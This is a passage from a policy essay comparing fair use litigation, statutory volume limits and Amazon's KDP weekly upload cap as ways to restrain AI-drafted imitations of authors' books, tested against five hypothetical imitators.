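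If Europe adopted a scale-based rule, American developers could not easily avoid it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* that the EU's AI Act applies its copyright obligations to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the training took place.

### Five imitators

Three designs are available. Judges could weigh volume case by case under the fourth fair use factor, Congress could write a number into the statute, or shops could limit what they accept. The simplest way to compare them is to apply each to the same five imitators:

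- a novelist who writes pastiche without AI
- a publisher whose ghostwriters continue a dead author's series with the estate's permission
- a person who publishes 200 AI-drafted romances a year
- a company that develops a general language model
- a service that fine-tunes a model on one living author without her consent and sells the results

Suppose that Congress passes a statute with one of two hypothetical limits. Under the first, a developer that copies more than 50,000 copyrighted books without a licence to train a text-writing model cannot claim fair use. Under the second, anyone who publishes more than 52 AI-drafted novels a year pays writers a fee for each additional one. The shop's limit is Amazon's current one of two new titles per format per week.

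| Imitator | Fourth factor | Limit on books copied | Limit on AI-drafted titles | Amazon's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelist working without AI | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Publisher with ghostwriters | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Person with 200 romances a year | Misses | Misses | Catches 148 | Catches 96 |
| Developer of a general model | Catches if authors prove dilution | Catches | Misses | Misses |
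| Service fine-tuned on one author | Probably catches | Misses | Misses | Misses |

Each design covers only one act, but different people copy the books, write the imitations and sell them, so no design covers everyone authors worry about.

### Case by case under the fourth factor

The fourth factor doesn't apply to the novelist working alone, because she has made no copies that need a fair use defense. It doesn't apply to the publisher either, because the estate has agreed. V. C. Andrews, who wrote *Flowers in the Attic*, died in 1986, and Andrew Neiderman has since written dozens of novels under her name with her estate's agreement. The fourth factor would apply to the publisher only if it had also copied other authors' books.

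The person with 200 romances would also not be liable, since she copied nobody's novels. Her books would count only as evidence against the developer of the model she used. The fine-tuned service has the highest risk of liability of the five, because it copied one author's books to win that author's readers. A judge could rule against it even if it sold very few imitations, so this design works best for close imitation, where volume matters least.

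The risk of error is high because the outcome depends on the evidence that each group of authors can afford to gather. The Copyright Alliance reminded Judge Stein that earlier fair use rulings do not dictate the result of a new case, even where the facts or technologies are similar. A developer could therefore win against one group of authors and lose to another over the same model. The process is also slow. The authors in New York have waited more than three years for a ruling on models that OpenAI has since replaced.

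A developer could try to avoid an American ruling by training abroad, since the US Copyright Act generally does not cover copies made in other countries. It could also have a university or charity copy the books and then use the resulting model. Courts would probably recognize a crude arrangement of that kind as evasion, but not necessarily a careful one.

This design does little harm to writers who work without models, apart from the risk that judges extend dilution to other kinds of copying. People who draft with models would lose more if a judge stopped a developer from offering a model.

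### A number in the statute

A numerical limit would avoid trials about lost sales. The limit on books copied is the easier of the two to enforce, because developers can record what they copy. It would easily cover a company that trained on the 196,000 books in Books3, but not the fine-tuned service, which needs only one author's books.

A limit low enough to cover the service would also cover harmless copying. If Congress set it at two books, it would cover a student who trained a small text-writing model on three novels by different writers for a class project. To cover the service but not the student, a drafter would have to base the rule on concentration instead of size, for example by covering any model whose fine-tuning texts come mostly from one living author. That rule would be about targeting an author, not about scale, because it would apply to the service even if the service had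 only ten customers.

The limit on AI-drafted titles has the opposite fault. It applies to the person with 200 romances but to neither company, because neither publishes anything. The figure of 52 is based on the output of the fastest human writers. Barbara Cartland, the English romance novelist, wrote 23 novels in her best year, and the Spanish romance writer Corín Tellado had a contract for a short novel every week. Almost no individual writer would exceed a limit based on their speed, even with heavy use of AI.

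A limit based on scale must apply only to AI-drafted books, because romance publishers such as Harlequin issue hundreds of novels by human authors each year. Enforcement would then depend on declarations or AI detectors. The detector Pangram has a false alarm rate of 0.04%, so testing each of the roughly 1.45 million human-written e-books released on Amazon in 2025 once would wrongly flag about 580. An earlier version of Pangram also classified nearly all the excerpts from fine-tuned models as human-written. Enforcing the limit with a detector would therefore wrongly accuse some honest publishers and miss the closest imitations.

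The rule would also be easy to evade. Coral Hart has used 21 pen names, and 200 romances spread over 21 names would average fewer than ten each. To prevent this, the government would have to count books by legal person, but a determined seller could still set up a company for every fifty books. The number would also become outdated, as the two-cent rate did, unless Congress let an agency revise it.

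A small press that publishes sixty novelists, all of whom draft with AI, would pay the fee even though each wrote only one book. It might respond by barring its authors from using AI or by publishing fewer of them. These responses are the main way this design would discourage people from writing.

### Amazon's weekly limit

Amazon already limits how many new titles a user can publish through its self-publishing service, Kindle Direct Publishing (KDP). In September 2023 it set the limit at three a day, a figure it confirmed to the Authors Guild. That still allowed more than a thousand a year. Publishers Weekly's *KDP Will Limit Daily Number of New Titles* reports that Amazon had seen no spike in publishing and expected the change to affect very few publishers.

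Amazon has since tightened the limit twice, to ten titles a week in 2025 and then, from 21 September 2026, to two per format per week. A writer can still issue the same two books as e-books, paperbacks and hardbacks, and the limit doesn't affect books already on sale (Holloway, 2026, *Amazon Cuts KDP Weekly Upload Limit*). The only reason Amazon gave was a "positive publishing experience for all authors", but Holloway, who reports for the Alliance of Independent Authors, has no doubt that AI-generated titles prompted the change.

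Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) compared archived copies of Amazon's guidelines and found that the wording of the disclosure rule had not changed. Amazon has responded to the surge with upload limits and identity checks but does not inspect the books' contents, according to The Blog Herald's *Self-publishing produced roughly one hundred thousand ebooks a month before ChatGPT* (2026).

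The limit applies however a book was written, so Amazon doesn't have to detect or define AI-drafted text. At two a week, an account can add 104 e-books a year, which is twice Tellado's pace and more than half of the 200 romances. The seller would have to sell the other 96 through another shop, hold them back, or combine several short novels in one title.

Amazon's limit is too loose to keep the total number of AI books down. Reimers and Waldfogel's figures imply that about 1.6 million e-books released in 2025 contained AI text, and fewer than 16,000 accounts could publish that many at 104 a year each. The limit restrains the most extreme sellers, but most people who try publishing AI books release only a few. Someone who sells two careful imitations of one thriller writer each year is far below the limit.

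Holloway points out that Amazon's limit on new titles hurts human authors who have a large backlist to put on sale. A novelist who has just recovered the rights to thirty old books would need fifteen weeks to publish them all. Amazon KDP's help page *What file formats are supported for eBook manuscripts?* invites people who expect to create many titles regularly to ask for an exception, but an author who is refused cannot appeal to a court.

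Tighter enforcement would bring more serious mistakes. People can get around a limit per account by opening more accounts, so Amazon has to work out which ones belong to the same person. *Why Amazon is Terminating Innocent Authors* (Umstattd, 2026) describes writers who wake up to find their accounts closed, all their books removed from the shop and their royalties withheld, with a reason too vague to answer. Umstattd is not writing about the weekly limit, but Amazon could do the same to a writer whose account it wrongly matched with someone else's. A self-published novelist on Kindle Unlimited may lose most of her income that way.

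Other shops can be stricter. Michael Tamblyn of Rakuten Kobo said his company had turned down 45% of the titles people tried to upload, so that its staff could give more time to human authors. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the rejected books were written by people.

Neither the First Amendment nor TRIPS prevents a shop from refusing books, so Amazon can immediately limit how many it accepts, a restriction that Congress probably cannot impose. Amazon can also reverse the policy without asking anyone. It sets the limit for its own reasons and earns money from every generated romance it sells. Novelists who lose readers to the books below the limit get no payment and have no say in what the limit is.
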